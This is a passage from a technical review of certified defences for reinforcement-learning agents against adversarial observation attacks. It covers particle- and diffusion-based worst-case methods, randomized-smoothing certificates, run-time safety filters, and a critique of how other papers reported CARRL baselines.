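For low-dimensional states, BP-DQN uses a recurrent neural network to maintain 30 weighted guesses, or particles, based on the history of observations and actions. The network turns each particle into a predicted state, and the agent takes the action whose lowest Q-value over the 30 predictions is highest. The network learns from only 30 runs, in which both the agent and the attacker act at random.

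For images, DP-DQN uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step. The model produces four cleaned versions of the observed frame, and the agent applies the worst-case rule to them. This exploits a weakness of ordinary pixel attacks, which produce images that the game could never show. For example, a white bar in Pong always has a brightness of 236, but an attack of 15 grey levels moves its pixels to values between 221 and 251.

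Both approximations may make the agents less cautious and more successful, but they give up the guarantee. The true state may not be among the 30 predictions or the four images, and the lowest value over a few samples can be far above the lowest value over the whole set. A strategic attacker may also produce histories unlike the random ones used to train the particle network.

### The gridworld and Atari results

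The gridworld is a continuous 10 × 10 map with walls, some gold and a bomb. The agent observes its two coordinates and moves 0.5 units in one of eight directions. It loses 1 point per step, gains 200 for the gold and loses 50 for the bomb. Each run lasts at most 100 steps, and the table gives average scores over ten runs. The gradient attack takes ten small steps towards the most harmful reading, while the learned attack, PA-AD, uses reinforcement learning to find its perturbations. SA-DQN, by Zhang and colleagues, trains a network to keep its action constant under small perturbations.

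| Agent | No attack | Gradient attack, radius 0.1 | Gradient attack, radius 0.5 | Learned attack, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 156.5 | 128 | −53 | −35.9 |
| SA-DQN | 20.8 | 46 | −100 | −67.8 |
| WocaR-DQN | −63 | −100 | −63.2 | −63.2 |
| BP-DQN | 163 | 165 | 176 | 177.2 |

A score of −100 in every run means the agent wandered for all 100 steps and reached neither the gold nor the bomb, much as CARRL's robot ran out of time. Sun and Zheng attribute the failures of SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN partly to loose interval bounds and partly to training on true states but acting on false ones. BP-DQN's lead is less certain against a third attack, MinBest, which makes the best action look unattractive. At a radius of 0.5, BP-DQN scored 114 and the plain DQN scored 98.2, with standard deviations above 100.

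In a gridworld ablation with the gradient attack at radius 0.5, the full method scored 176. The trained BP-DQN network scored −71 when it took its minimum over random states from the whole uncertainty set instead of the predicted states. A plain DQN acting on a single predicted state scored 45.7. So in the gridworld the agent needed both the worst-case rule and a smaller set. The −71 score is the most direct evidence that ignoring past readings can make the rule fail, although the network had trained with small sets and may have done badly partly because the large ones were new to it.

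The Atari tests use Pong and Freeway, a game in which the player crosses a busy road. DP-DQN-O uses a standard diffusion model, and DP-DQN-F uses a faster, compressed one. The scores under attack are for the learned attack with a radius of 15 grey levels.

| Agent | Pong, no attack | Pong, attacked | Freeway, no attack | Freeway, attacked | Frames per second in Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21 | −21 | 34 | 0 | – |
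| SA-DQN | 21 | −20 | 30 | 0 | 502 |
| WocaR-DQN | 21 | −21 | 31.2 | 21.6 | 635 |
| DP-DQN-O | 19.9 | 19.3 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 6.6 |
| DP-DQN-F | 20.8 | 18.2 | 31.2 | 28.9 | 93 |

DP-DQN keeps most of its score under attack but loses some when there is no attack, up to five points in Freeway. WocaR-DQN scored 21.6 by moving forward whatever the image showed, but only 12.3 under a weaker attack of three grey levels.

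In Pong, the diffusion model accounts for most of the performance. Under the learned attack, a plain DQN with one purified image scored 18.8, against 19.3 for the full method. The worst-case rule with random images from the uncertainty set scored −21, but this is weak evidence about certified bounds, because a few random samples give almost no information about the minimum over 28,224 pixels.

Sun and Zheng describe DP-DQN as independent of the attack's size, because they trained a single policy against attacks of one grey level and tested it against all three sizes. However, they gave DP-DQN-O 10 denoising steps against the two smaller attacks and 30 against the largest, and in Pong they chose DP-DQN-F's settings separately for each attack. They report that extra steps do not reduce the score, so a designer could use 30 steps throughout, although this would make it slower.

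Speed is the main practical drawback. DP-DQN-O runs at 6.6 frames per second on a high-end graphics card, or about 150 ms per decision. In the gridworld, BP-DQN makes 192 decisions per second, against 607 for SA-DQN. Training took about 9 hours for BP-DQN, compared with 3 to 3.5 hours for SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN. In Pong it took 43 to 50 hours, against 38 for SA-DQN and 50 for WocaR-DQN.

Training also relied on clean data. When an attacker was active during training and only 30 clean runs were available, BP-DQN's score against the gradient attack at radius 0.5 fell from 176 to 56. DP-DQN-F lost much less in Freeway, about two points when tested without an attack.

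A later attack defeats the purification. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to generate realistic false images, such as a street scene with the pedestrian removed, that have no visible noise to clean away. Attacking every step reduced DP-DQN's score in Pong to −20.6. A second version, which shows the agent an imaginary run that is consistent from frame to frame, reduced it to −21 by attacking only a quarter of the steps. In Freeway, this second version left DP-DQN with 7.4 points, compared with about 29 under ordinary pixel attacks. These attacks ignore the pixel limit, so a certificate for a box of pixel changes would not cover them either.

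### Weighing the likely states

Belaire and colleagues (2024), who argue against using the worst case, replace the minimum with an average over states that a sensible attacker might be hiding. Their adversarial counterfactual error is $V(o)-U(b)$, where $V(o)$ is the value of a policy if the reading $o$ were true and nobody attacked, and $U(b)$ is the value of the same policy under attack, when the agent has only a belief $b$ about the true state.

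This difference is hard to compute, so they train on a substitute that adds up differences in reward:

$$\delta(o)=R\bigl(o,\pi(o)\bigr)-R\bigl(b(o),\pi(o)\bigr)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta(o')\bigr],$$

where $R(b,a)$ is the reward averaged over the belief and $o'$ is the next reading. Their earlier regret method subtracted the lowest reward at any neighbouring state, so the change is from the worst neighbour to a weighted average. They prove that the substitute differs from the true error by at most $\gamma K\Xi/(1-\gamma)$. Here $K$ is the highest value of any state, and $\Xi$ limits the difference between the next-state probabilities predicted from the reading and the probabilities of the next reading under the belief. With $\gamma=0.97$, the limit exceeds $K$ once $\Xi$ passes about 3%, so the theorem supports the substitute only for mild attacks.

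Training maximises ordinary value minus $\lambda$ times $\delta$. In an invented example with one decision, going straight earns 1.0 if the reading is true and an average of 0.2 over the likely states, so $\delta$ is 0.8. Bearing right earns 0.6 and 0.5, so $\delta$ is 0.1. The scores are $1-0.8\lambda$ and $0.6-0.1\lambda$, and the agent bears right once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.57. At $\lambda=1$ the reward at the reading cancels out of each score, so the agent maximises its average reward under its belief.

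The belief comes from a guess about the attacker's aims. The simpler version, A2B, gives a state more weight the more the policy's action probabilities there differ from those at the reading, because an attacker gains nothing by hiding a state in which the agent would have acted the same way. The second version, A3B, also accounts for whether the attacker had a better option. For each state, it divides the change in action probabilities caused by the actual reading by the change that the strongest available attack would cause, then weights the state by the exponential of this ratio.

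If the search finds the strongest attack, the ratio lies between 0 and 1, so no state can have more than $e\approx2.7$ times the weight of another. For example, two states with ratios of 1 and 0.1 get weights of 71% and 29%. The belief therefore stays fairly even across the states, which protects the agent against a wrong guess about the attacker, but it never rules out a state. Both versions measure changes in action, not losses, so a harmless switch to a neighbouring heading can count as much as a turn into a pedestrian.

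The main version of the trained policy uses only the current reading and computes no belief at run time, so it runs as fast as an undefended one. Belaire and colleagues report that it scores higher under attack than a CARRL baseline, but their method requires retraining and gives no lower bound on any action's value.

### Adjusting the radius

A fixed radius is a compromise between situations where an error hardly matters and situations where it could be fatal. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts the attack's strength to the state during training. A strong attack on a narrow bridge can make the task impossible even for the best policy, so the agent learns nothing from it, whereas the agent can recover from the same attack on open ground.

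Their rule limits the attack so that some policy can still obtain at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the achievable reward. For example, if an action is worth 1 without an attack and 0 under the strongest one, then $\alpha=0.3$ means some policy must still be able to obtain at least 0.3. In a small gridworld with attacks on the agent's movements, ordinary worst-case planning avoided the path to the goal, while planning with $\alpha=0.3$ reached it. The method changes how hard the training is, but the finished agent does not adjust a radius as it runs.

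Protected, a 2024 method by Liu and colleagues, adapts after deployment. According to Belaire and colleagues, it trains a set of policies and shifts weight between them over 800 complete runs against the attacker. They object that a self-driving car cannot wait until after a crash to adapt. Sun and Zheng suggest using data collected online to adapt a trained policy to the actual attack, but do not test this.

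A search of the literature found no method that adjusts CARRL's assumed radius while the agent runs. The example on the line suggests why this is hard. If the reading rises by 2.5 while the agent moves by exactly 1, the errors in the two readings differ by 1.5, so at least one of them is 0.75 or more in size. This would show that an assumed radius of 0.5 is too small. But no series of readings can prove that a radius is too large, because an attacker may leave the readings accurate for an hour and then change them by as much as he can.

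## Sampling-based certificates and run-time safety filters

An agent can also bound a value without looking inside the network. It runs the network on many copies of its observation, each with random noise added, and averages the results. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses such averages to calculate how wrong an observation can be before the agent's action changes.

### Averaging Q-values over noise

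For a noise level $\sigma$, the *smoothed Q-value* of an action is

$$\widetilde Q(o,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\Delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\bigl[Q(o+\Delta,a)\bigr],$$

and the agent takes the action for which it is highest. This is the QMDP rule with the network's Q-values in place of $Q^*$ and a Gaussian belief centred on the reading.

The network's Q-values may jump within a few centimetres, but the smoothed ones can't, because two nearby readings produce noisy copies from almost the same region. How fast they can change depends on the range of the network's output. If all Q-values lie between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, one can rescale the smoothed value to lie between 0 and 1:

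$$p_a=\frac{\widetilde Q(o,a)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}.$$

The smoothed value falls fastest if the network outputs $V_{\max}$ on one side of a flat boundary and $V_{\min}$ on the other. Then $p_a$ is the share of noisy readings that land on the high side, and $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_a)$ is the distance from the original reading to the boundary, counted as negative if that reading is on the low side. An error in the reading can change this distance by at most the length of the error. The same limit on the change in $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_a)$ holds for any network with outputs between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$.

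An error can lower the best action's distance and raise the runner-up's at the same time. The action therefore stays the same for every error shorter than half the gap between them, which is the certified radius in CROP:

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Bigr).$$

Here action 1 has the highest smoothed value and action 2 the second highest. If the pedestrian's true position is within $r$ of the reading, the robot takes the same action it would have taken if the reading had been exact, though that action may not be a good one.

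### A worked example

Suppose the robot adds noise of 0.20 m to each coordinate of the pedestrian's position, and its smoothed Q-values are 0.60 for bearing right and 0.35 for going straight. Returns in its task lie between −0.25 and 1, so the rescaled values are 0.68 and 0.48. The corresponding distances are 9.4 cm and −1.0 cm, and half the gap between them is 5.2 cm. No position error shorter than 5.2 cm can stop the robot from bearing right.

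The result depends on knowing the range. With a range from −1 to 2 and the same smoothed values, the radius would fall to 2.1 cm. Nobody knows a Q-network's range in advance, whereas a classifier's probabilities always lie between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues estimate the range from sample runs and clip any output that falls outside it. Clipping keeps the certificate valid, but only for the clipped network. If the range is too narrow, clipping can erase real differences between actions.

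The agent can only estimate the averages. With $m$ noisy copies, Hoeffding's inequality says that the estimate of one average is too high by more than

$$(V_{\max}-V_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2m}}$$

with probability at most $\alpha$, and likewise for too low. The agent subtracts this amount from the best action's value and adds it to the runner-up's before computing the radius. In the example, with $\alpha=5\%$, the correction has a large effect:

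| Noisy copies | Correction | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Exact average | 0 | 5.2 cm |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 4.5 cm |
| 1,000 | 0.048 | 3.2 cm |
| 100 | 0.153 | None |

When there is no certificate, CROP takes the action with the highest estimate anyway.

Wu and colleagues put the confidence over $N$ attacked steps at $(1-\alpha)^N$, which is about 8% for 50 steps. Strictly, it is lower, because each decision relies on at least two estimates, any of which may fail. However, Hoeffding's inequality is usually pessimistic, and reducing $\alpha$ to 0.1% would bring their figure back to 95% with only 2.3 times as many copies for the same correction.

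### Ranking actions by their worst case

The same argument gives a lower bound on each smoothed value. For every state $s$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the reading,

$$\widetilde Q(s,a)\ \ge\ V_{\min}+(V_{\max}-V_{\min})\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_a)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.10$ m, the bounds in the example are 0.36 for bearing right and 0.11 for going straight. Ranking actions by these bounds gives the same order as ranking them by their averages, whatever the radius, because the formula applies the same increasing function to every action. The bound limits how far a smoothed value can fall, but it doesn't make the choice more cautious. Fast-Lin, by contrast, subtracts more from an action whose value depends strongly on the pedestrian's position.

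Percentiles would restore this difference. CROP uses them to bound the total reward of a run, and the same theorem applies to a single Q-value. If the true state is within $\varepsilon$ of the reading, an action's median Q-value under noise around the true state is at least the $\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)$ quantile of its Q-value under noise around the reading. For $\varepsilon/\sigma=0.5$, this is the 31st percentile.

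Suppose going straight is worth 0.80 on 65% of the noisy copies and 0.30 on the other 35%, while bearing right is worth 0.60 on all of them. Going straight has the higher average, 0.625, but its 31st percentile is 0.30, so the robot would bear right. This percentile version needs no value range, but it still ignores any danger that appears on fewer than 31% of the copies. The exact worst-case rule would account for such a danger if it lay inside the uncertainty set.

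### Sampling compared with bound propagation

| | Bound propagation in CARRL | Smoothing in CROP |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the network | Weights and structure | Outputs only |
| Work per decision | One pass with bounds | 10,000 plain passes in the tests |
| Uncertainty set | Box, ellipse or diamond | Ball, or ellipse if the noise differs by input |
| Chance that a bound is wrong | None | Set by the designer |
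| Network covered | The original one | The smoothed one |
| Result | A lower bound for each action | A radius within which the action stays the same |

Smoothing suits large networks better, because its formula is no looser for a deep network than for a shallow one. Wu and colleagues apply it to Atari agents and consider CARRL suitable only for tasks with few inputs. But 10,000 passes took them 2 to 9 seconds on graphics cards, and a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 2 to 9 metres between decisions. The pedestrian network is far smaller, with roughly 5,000 weights, so 10,000 passes need about 50 million multiplications, which a desktop processor can do in a fraction of a second.

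A ball is a poor fit when every input can be wrong by a fixed amount. The smallest ball that contains a square around the pedestrian has a radius 1.41 times the square's half-width. For Pong's 28,224 pixels, the factor is 168. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attack that changes every pixel by one grey level out of 255 therefore has a length of 0.66.

The certificate covers only the smoothed network. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports a mean certified radius of 0.207 for policies smoothed after training. However, acting with smoothing at a noise level of 0.10 lowered the success rate without an attack to about 65% for every policy tested. The paper therefore recommends running the unsmoothed policy and using the certificate to check how smooth training has made it. That is a sensible use of the certificate, but the guarantee doesn't apply to the unsmoothed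 policy.

### What the certified radii look like

In the game Freeway, the certified radius depended mainly on how the agent had been trained, and smoothing helped most where training had already made the network stable. Wu and colleagues found that RadialRL, which trains against a worst-case loss, reached its largest radius, 1.6, at a noise level of 1.0. SA-DQN exceeded 2.0 at a noise level of 4.0, with no loss of score in the absence of an attack. If the input had as many pixels as Pong's, these radii would cover changes of two to three grey levels on every pixel. An ordinary DQN's score fell quickly as the noise grew, and its radius stayed small.

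Suitable noise levels were far lower in Pong, between 0.01 and 0.03. The radii were low while the ball flew towards the opponent, rose rapidly as it approached the agent's paddle, and dropped again once the opponent had missed it. The radius was largest when the choice of action mattered most, because one action was then clearly better than the others. A small radius often means only that the actions have similar values, so a designer who treated it as a warning of danger would intervene at the wrong moments.

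### Agents trained for smoothing

*Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) reports that earlier smoothed agents scored much lower than unsmoothed agents without an attack and hardly better under one. Those smoothed agents had never trained with the smoothing noise. To address this, the paper introduces S-DQN, which trains a second network to remove the noise from the input to an already trained DQN.

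S-DQN also replaces the average with a vote. Each noisy copy counts as one vote for the action with the highest Q-value, and the vote shares replace $p_1$ and $p_2$ in the radius formula. Shares lie between 0 and 1, so the agent needs no value range. With a noise level of 0.20 m, shares of 80% and 15% give a radius of 19 cm. Votes don't reflect the size of a loss, so an action that is slightly better on 51% of the copies and disastrous on the rest wins.

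Under the strongest attack, S-DQN and a version for continuous actions averaged 2.16 times the score of earlier smoothed agents and 2.13 times that of robustly trained agents without smoothing. Sun and colleagues also found that standard attacks made smoothed agents look safer than they were. Their attack adds noise before computing the gradient, so it targets the noisy inputs on which the agent acts. The table gives S-DQN's scores when either attack can change each pixel by 0.05, or about 13 grey levels.

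| Game | No attack | Standard gradient attack | Attack designed for smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

The gradient attack on CARRL's robot likewise took no account of the defence.

### Certifying the reward of a whole run

Smoothing can also bound total reward, which a radius for one step does not. CROP's most precise method searches every sequence of actions that an attacker could cause from a given starting state. This search requires a deterministic environment, the computation can grow exponentially, and some searches took four to five days. Kumar and colleagues instead certify the total reward directly, which allows individual actions to change under attack. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtains such bounds by convex optimisation. The paper criticises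 CROP for covering only attackers who do not adapt, but according to CROP's appendix, only one of its three methods has this weakness, the one that smooths the whole run at once.

Li and colleagues extend these bounds to a measure of reward that penalises variation between runs. Moderate risk aversion in training raised the certified bound, but too much made the policies overly conservative and lowered it. All these methods evaluate a fixed smoothed policy in advance, so they don't help an agent choose its next action.

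### Filters that replace unsafe actions

A *run-time safety filter* lets an ordinary policy choose actions and intervenes only when an action would lead to an unsafe state. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides such a filter into a fallback policy, a monitor that checks each proposed action, and a rule for overriding it. Some filters switch to the fallback, which can make the motion jerky if the policy keeps heading for the safety limit. Others solve a small optimisation problem to find the safe action closest to the proposed one.

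The monitor relies on a *safe set*, which contains no forbidden states and which the system can stay inside from any state in it, given the right actions. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is one way to find such a set. It assigns each state a safety value, which is the smallest distance from failure the system would reach from then on under the best possible control. Unlike a Q-value, the safety value depends only on the worst moment, so progress towards the goal can't offset a risk of collision.

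For example, a robot that drives towards a wall at 1 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s² needs 0.5 m to stop, so its safety value is its distance from the wall minus 0.5 m. At 0.8 m the value is 0.3. If the robot chooses an action every half second, driving on until the next choice would leave it 0.3 m from the wall with a value of −0.2, so the filter makes it brake.

Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, train a network $V$ to represent such a set. With the sign chosen so that safe states have $V\ge0$, the filter's rule is

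$$\text{action}=\begin{cases}u & \text{if } V\bigl(f(x,u)\bigr)\ge 0,\\ \pi_b(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the proposed action, $f$ the model of the dynamics and $\pi_b$ the backup controller. Before deployment, an exact solver proves that the set contains no forbidden states and that the backup never leaves it. If the system starts inside, it then stays inside forever, because every accepted action leads back into the set and so does every backup action. This is much stronger than CARRL's certificate for a single decision, and each check takes only a few network evaluations.

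Unlike CARRL, the filter needs a model of the dynamics, a definition of failure and a backup that works. The proof also assumes that the verified model of the system under the backup exactly matches the real system throughout the set. No real car meets that condition, so the proof doesn't cover the tests on a physical RoboRacer racing car. The absence of violations in those tests is still encouraging evidence that the filter tolerates model error. In the pedestrian task, the model would also have to limit how fast the pedestrian can walk and turn. Wang and colleagues recommend learning the safety value by reinforcement learning when the system is available only as a black box, but a value learned this way can be wrong, just as a Q-value can.

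### Checking a certificate during operation

Proving a certificate over all possible states takes a very large amount of computation when the states have many dimensions. Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates shift the work of verification without removing it. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check only the states that the system could reach soon. With 100 grid points per dimension, covering a six-dimensional space takes $10^{12}$ points, while a single path through it takes about 100. The reachable region is wider than one path, so the actual reduction is smaller.

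Their monitor checks a *barrier function*, which is negative in every unsafe state and may decrease only slowly as it approaches zero. At each observation, the monitor computes a set containing all the states reachable within a short horizon and verifies that the barrier's conditions hold there. If a vehicle needs 2 seconds to stop and the monitor observes it every 0.1 seconds, the horizon is 2.2 seconds and each check must finish within 0.1 seconds. A passed check guarantees that the conditions hold for at least the next 2 seconds.

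The monitor needs no access to the controller, but it needs a reliable outer limit on how the system can move. It can raise false alarms, because the enclosed region includes states the system will never reach. An alarm doesn't select an action, so the designer has to supply a fail-safe. Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite rendezvous, where it detected violations with little overhead.

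### When the filter's reading is wrong

Both methods' guarantees assume that the system observes its true state. Suppose the robot is 0.8 m from the wall but measures 1.1 m. The predicted distance after the next half second is 0.6 m and the safety value is 0.1, so the filter lets the robot drive on. The robot is actually 0.3 m from the wall by then, and even with full braking it hits the wall at 0.63 m/s.

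A margin would prevent this. If the reading can be wrong by 0.3 m, the filter should accept an action only when the predicted safety value is at least 0.3. The margin restores the guarantee in this example because braking works whatever the reading. The racing car's backup computes its steering from the same reading as the filter, so a proof would also have to cover the effect of reading errors on the backup. The monitor's designer could start the reachable region from the whole uncertainty set instead of a single state.

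An agent could compute a lower bound on the safety value over the uncertainty set, as CARRL does for Q-values, and accept an action only if that bound is at least zero. Zongo and Wei's filter for drones already allows for position errors.

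## Comparisons by other researchers

Roman Belaire and his co-authors report scores for CARRL in two papers. *Probabilistic Perspectives on Error Minimization in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024), an earlier version of their counterfactual-error paper, uses CARRL as a baseline on driving tasks and Atari games. *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* gives the same scores. Its earlier version, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Regret Neighborhoods* (Belaire, Varakantham and Lo, 2023), did not include CARRL.

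In the Atari games, CARRL scored much lower than an undefended agent when there was no attack, but much higher under attack. On a simulated motorway, it gave almost no protection. These results are weak evidence about the original method, because the two papers report the same scores but attribute them to different attacks, and neither gives the radius assumed for CARRL.

### Tasks, attacks and scores

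The driving simulator has four tasks with discrete actions: motorway traffic (highway-fast), merging, a roundabout and an intersection. The agent scores by covering distance without a serious collision. Both papers also test simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, but leave CARRL out of those results. The omission is sensible because the robots' actions are continuous and CARRL's published rule needs a list of discrete actions to compare.

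The counterfactual-error paper uses two attacks that look only one step ahead. Maximal action difference (MAD), from Zhang and colleagues, searches for the false observation that most changes the agent's action probabilities, whether or not the new action is harmful. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes ten small steps along the network's gradient and moves the observation back inside the permitted radius whenever it leaves. The attack radius is 0.15 for MAD and 0.1 for PGD. Each score averages five trained policies, with 50 episodes each.

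The regret paper uses both PGD and a "worst-case policy", a second DQN that learns by trial and error which false observation near the true state lowers the agent's total score. Belaire and colleagues let the attacker act only on every second step in the driving tasks and every fifth step in Atari, because stronger attacks sometimes made every agent fail.

The regret paper also includes an undefended DQN, the closest available stand-in for CARRL's network without the rule.

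| Task | DQN, no attack | CARRL, no attack | DQN, worst-case policy | CARRL, worst-case policy | DQN, PGD | CARRL, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway-fast | 24.91 | 24.4 | 3.68 | 4.86 | 15.71 | 12.43 |
| Merge | 14.83 | 12.6 | 6.97 | 12.6 | 10.82 | 12.02 |
| Roundabout | 9.55 | 9.75 | 8.97 | 9.75 | 9.01 | 5.92 |
| Intersection | 9.9 | 8.0 | 1.31 | 7.5 | 8.61 | 9.0 |
| Pong | 21 | 13 | −21 | 11 | −21 | 6 |
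| Freeway | 33.9 | 18.5 | 0 | 19.1 | 2 | 15.4 |
| BankHeist | 1,325 | 849 | 0 | 830 | 0.4 | 790 |
| RoadRunner | 43,380 | 26,510 | 1,193 | 24,480 | 3,940 | 22,100 |

In Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner, CARRL scored 36% to 45% less than the DQN when nobody attacked, but neither attack lowered CARRL's score by more than 17%. Against the worst-case policy, CARRL has a higher average score than the DQN across attacked and unattacked games only if more than about 45% of games are attacked in Freeway, or more than 20% in Pong.

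On merge, CARRL scored 12.6 with and without the worst-case policy. An agent that takes the same actions whatever it observes would also score the same in both cases, as WocaR-DQN did in Freeway by always moving forward. The certified rule could behave this way when the assumed radius is large. A log of the agent's actions would be enough to check this, but neither paper includes one.

On highway-fast, the assumed radius seems instead to have been too small to change many actions, since CARRL's scores are close to the DQN's both without an attack and against the worst-case policy. PGD lowered CARRL's score more than the DQN's on this task, and much more on the roundabout.

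CARRL did better than one might expect compared with agents trained to be robust. In the column that the two papers label differently, it beat both RadialRL and WocaR-RL on merge and the roundabout and scored between them in RoadRunner. A3B, the belief-based method from the counterfactual-error paper, beat CARRL on all eight tasks in that column.

### The same scores under different attacks

The regret paper and the counterfactual-error paper both report scores of 4.86 and 12.43 for CARRL on highway-fast. The 4.86 is the score against the worst-case policy in the regret paper, but against MAD in the counterfactual-error paper. Both papers give 12.43 as the score against PGD, but one uses an attack radius of 3/255 (about 0.012) and the other uses 0.1. The reported spreads also match to the last digit, so the scores almost certainly don't come from separate experiments.

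The scores of an undefended agent trained with PPO, an algorithm that learns a policy directly, are even older. The agent's two scores under attack on highway-fast already appear in the first version of the regret paper.

| Paper | Attack behind PPO's 13.63 | Attack behind PPO's 15.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Regret paper, first version | A policy trained to defeat a DQN | One gradient step, radius 1 |
| Regret paper, later version | Worst-case policy | PGD, radius 3/255 |
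| Counterfactual-error paper | MAD, radius 0.15 | Ten-step PGD, radius 0.1 |

The researchers probably carried old scores into new papers and changed the descriptions of the attacks. If so, readers can't tell from the papers which attack CARRL faced. An attacker trained against CARRL itself would have been a serious test of the rule, but one trained against another agent, or one that used MAD on the undefended network, would have been much easier to withstand.

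The scores for undefended PPO also differ between the papers, sometimes by enough to change whether CARRL appears to improve on it. On merge without an attack, PPO scores 11.08 in the regret paper and 14.94 in the counterfactual-error paper, so CARRL's 12.6 looks like an improvement only in the regret paper. On the roundabout under PGD, CARRL scores 5.92 in both papers, but PPO scores 9.09 in one and 3.92 in the other.

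The reported spreads are also ambiguous. The first regret paper describes the numbers after the ± sign as variances, while the counterfactual-error paper describes them as standard deviations, although many of the numbers are the same in both papers. On highway-fast, CARRL beat the DQN by 1.2 points against the worst-case policy. With 500 episodes for each agent, that lead is 3.7 standard errors if the numbers are variances but only 0.7 if they are standard deviations.

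### Was the baseline the original method?

Belaire and colleagues call CARRL "a simple but robust minimax method" in their experiments, which fits the original method. In their review of earlier work, however, they place it among methods that add a penalty for vulnerability to the training loss. The original method has no such penalty and never changes the network's weights.

The main text also describes every method on the driving tasks as a PPO version, but the appendix attributes the same scores to DQN versions. PPO does not learn a Q-value for each action, so a PPO version would have to use the logit variant or a separately trained Q-network.

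The most important omission is the radius assumed for CARRL. CARRL's reward depends heavily on it, so a single score at an unknown radius is weak evidence of how well the rule works.

The papers also don't explain how CARRL computed its bounds, which matters most for Atari. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 lets every pixel change by about 26 grey levels. Fast-Lin's bounds on an ordinary convolutional network would then probably be too loose to rank the actions usefully, yet CARRL scored 13 in Pong. Perhaps it assumed a much smaller radius, ran on a network trained for robustness, or took its minimum over a few sampled images instead of computing a bound. Sampling would give the agent no certificate. The answer may be in the published code for the counterfactual-error paper.

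*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, which introduced RadialRL, describes CARRL correctly but places it in a separate line of research on fixed networks. Its named baselines, RS-DQN and SA-DQN, both change the training, as RadialRL does. These baselines are reasonable for a paper about training, but comparing against them doesn't show whether retraining protects an agent better than changing how it chooses actions.

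In 2026, Wei and colleagues reported scores for an unrelated driving method that shares the acronym CARRL. Those scores come from an unprotected left turn in the traffic simulator SUMO and do not belong in this comparison.

### A fair test

A fair test would run the same trained DQN with and without the rule. Setting the assumed radius to zero turns the rule off, so both agents can use the same code and weights. The tester should repeat this with perhaps ten separately trained networks and start both agents from the same positions in each pair of runs.

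The assumed and attack radii should use the same units and the same shape of uncertainty set. For each attack radius, the tester could try assumed radii that are half as large, equal and twice as large. When the assumed radius is half the attack radius, any improvement may come from caution alone. At the other two settings, the tester can check whether the chosen action's loss in network Q-values ever exceeds the certificate. If it does, the code contains an error.

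The attack has to target the rule the agent uses. A thorough search is easy in the pedestrian task because only two coordinates can be false. With an attack radius of 0.23 m, a grid of 41 × 41 false positions has a spacing of just over 1 cm. The attacker finds the certified rule's action at each position, then gives the agent the position whose action has the lowest Q-value in the true state. At the published average of 1.85 ms per decision, this takes about 3 seconds per step, so 500 runs of 50 steps would take about 22 hours on one processor, which is acceptable for an offline test.

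This search resembles Greedy Worst-Case Reward, a measure from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*. To compute it, the tester bounds every action's Q-value over the possible observations. An attacker might be able to cause any action whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound of any action. The agent takes whichever of these actions has the lowest Q-value in the true state, and the tester adds up the rewards.

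Suppose the bounds are 0.50 to 0.70 for bearing right, 0.10 to 0.65 for going straight and 0.20 to 0.45 for bearing left. Bearing right has the highest lower bound, 0.50. Of the other two actions, only going straight has an upper bound above 0.50, so an attacker might be able to make the undefended agent go straight but cannot make it bear left. If going straight has a lower value than bearing right in the true state, the measure assumes that the agent goes straight.

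The measure needs only one decision per step. With two possible actions at each of 50 steps, trying every sequence would take about $10^{15}$ runs. But the measure's list of actions assumes that the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value at the reading. CARRL uses the certified rule instead, so the tester needs the actions that rule would choose, which the grid search finds.

The grid search and the greedy measure look only one step ahead, so the tester should also use reinforcement learning to train two attackers, one against the agent with the rule switched on and one against the undefended agent. Each attacker should train until its results level off. In the regret paper, the worst-case policies trained for only 10,000 frames. Belaire and colleagues consider this enough for a simple problem, but it may miss stronger attacks.

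For each condition, including accurate observations, the results should give the share of runs that end at the goal, in a collision or in a timeout, alongside the mean reward. The driving scores above combine progress and safety, so a low score might mean that the car crashed or that it drove slowly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the collision rate from 8% to 5% at the 5% significance level, the tester needs about 1,060 independent runs per agent. Paired starting positions may reduce that number.

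It would also be useful to compare CARRL with an undefended agent that treats the pedestrian as larger than she is. The tester could increase the radius this agent assumes for her until it takes as long to reach the goal as CARRL does with accurate observations, then compare the two agents' collisions under attack. If CARRL has fewer, its advantage doesn't come only from a general tendency to stay farther away.

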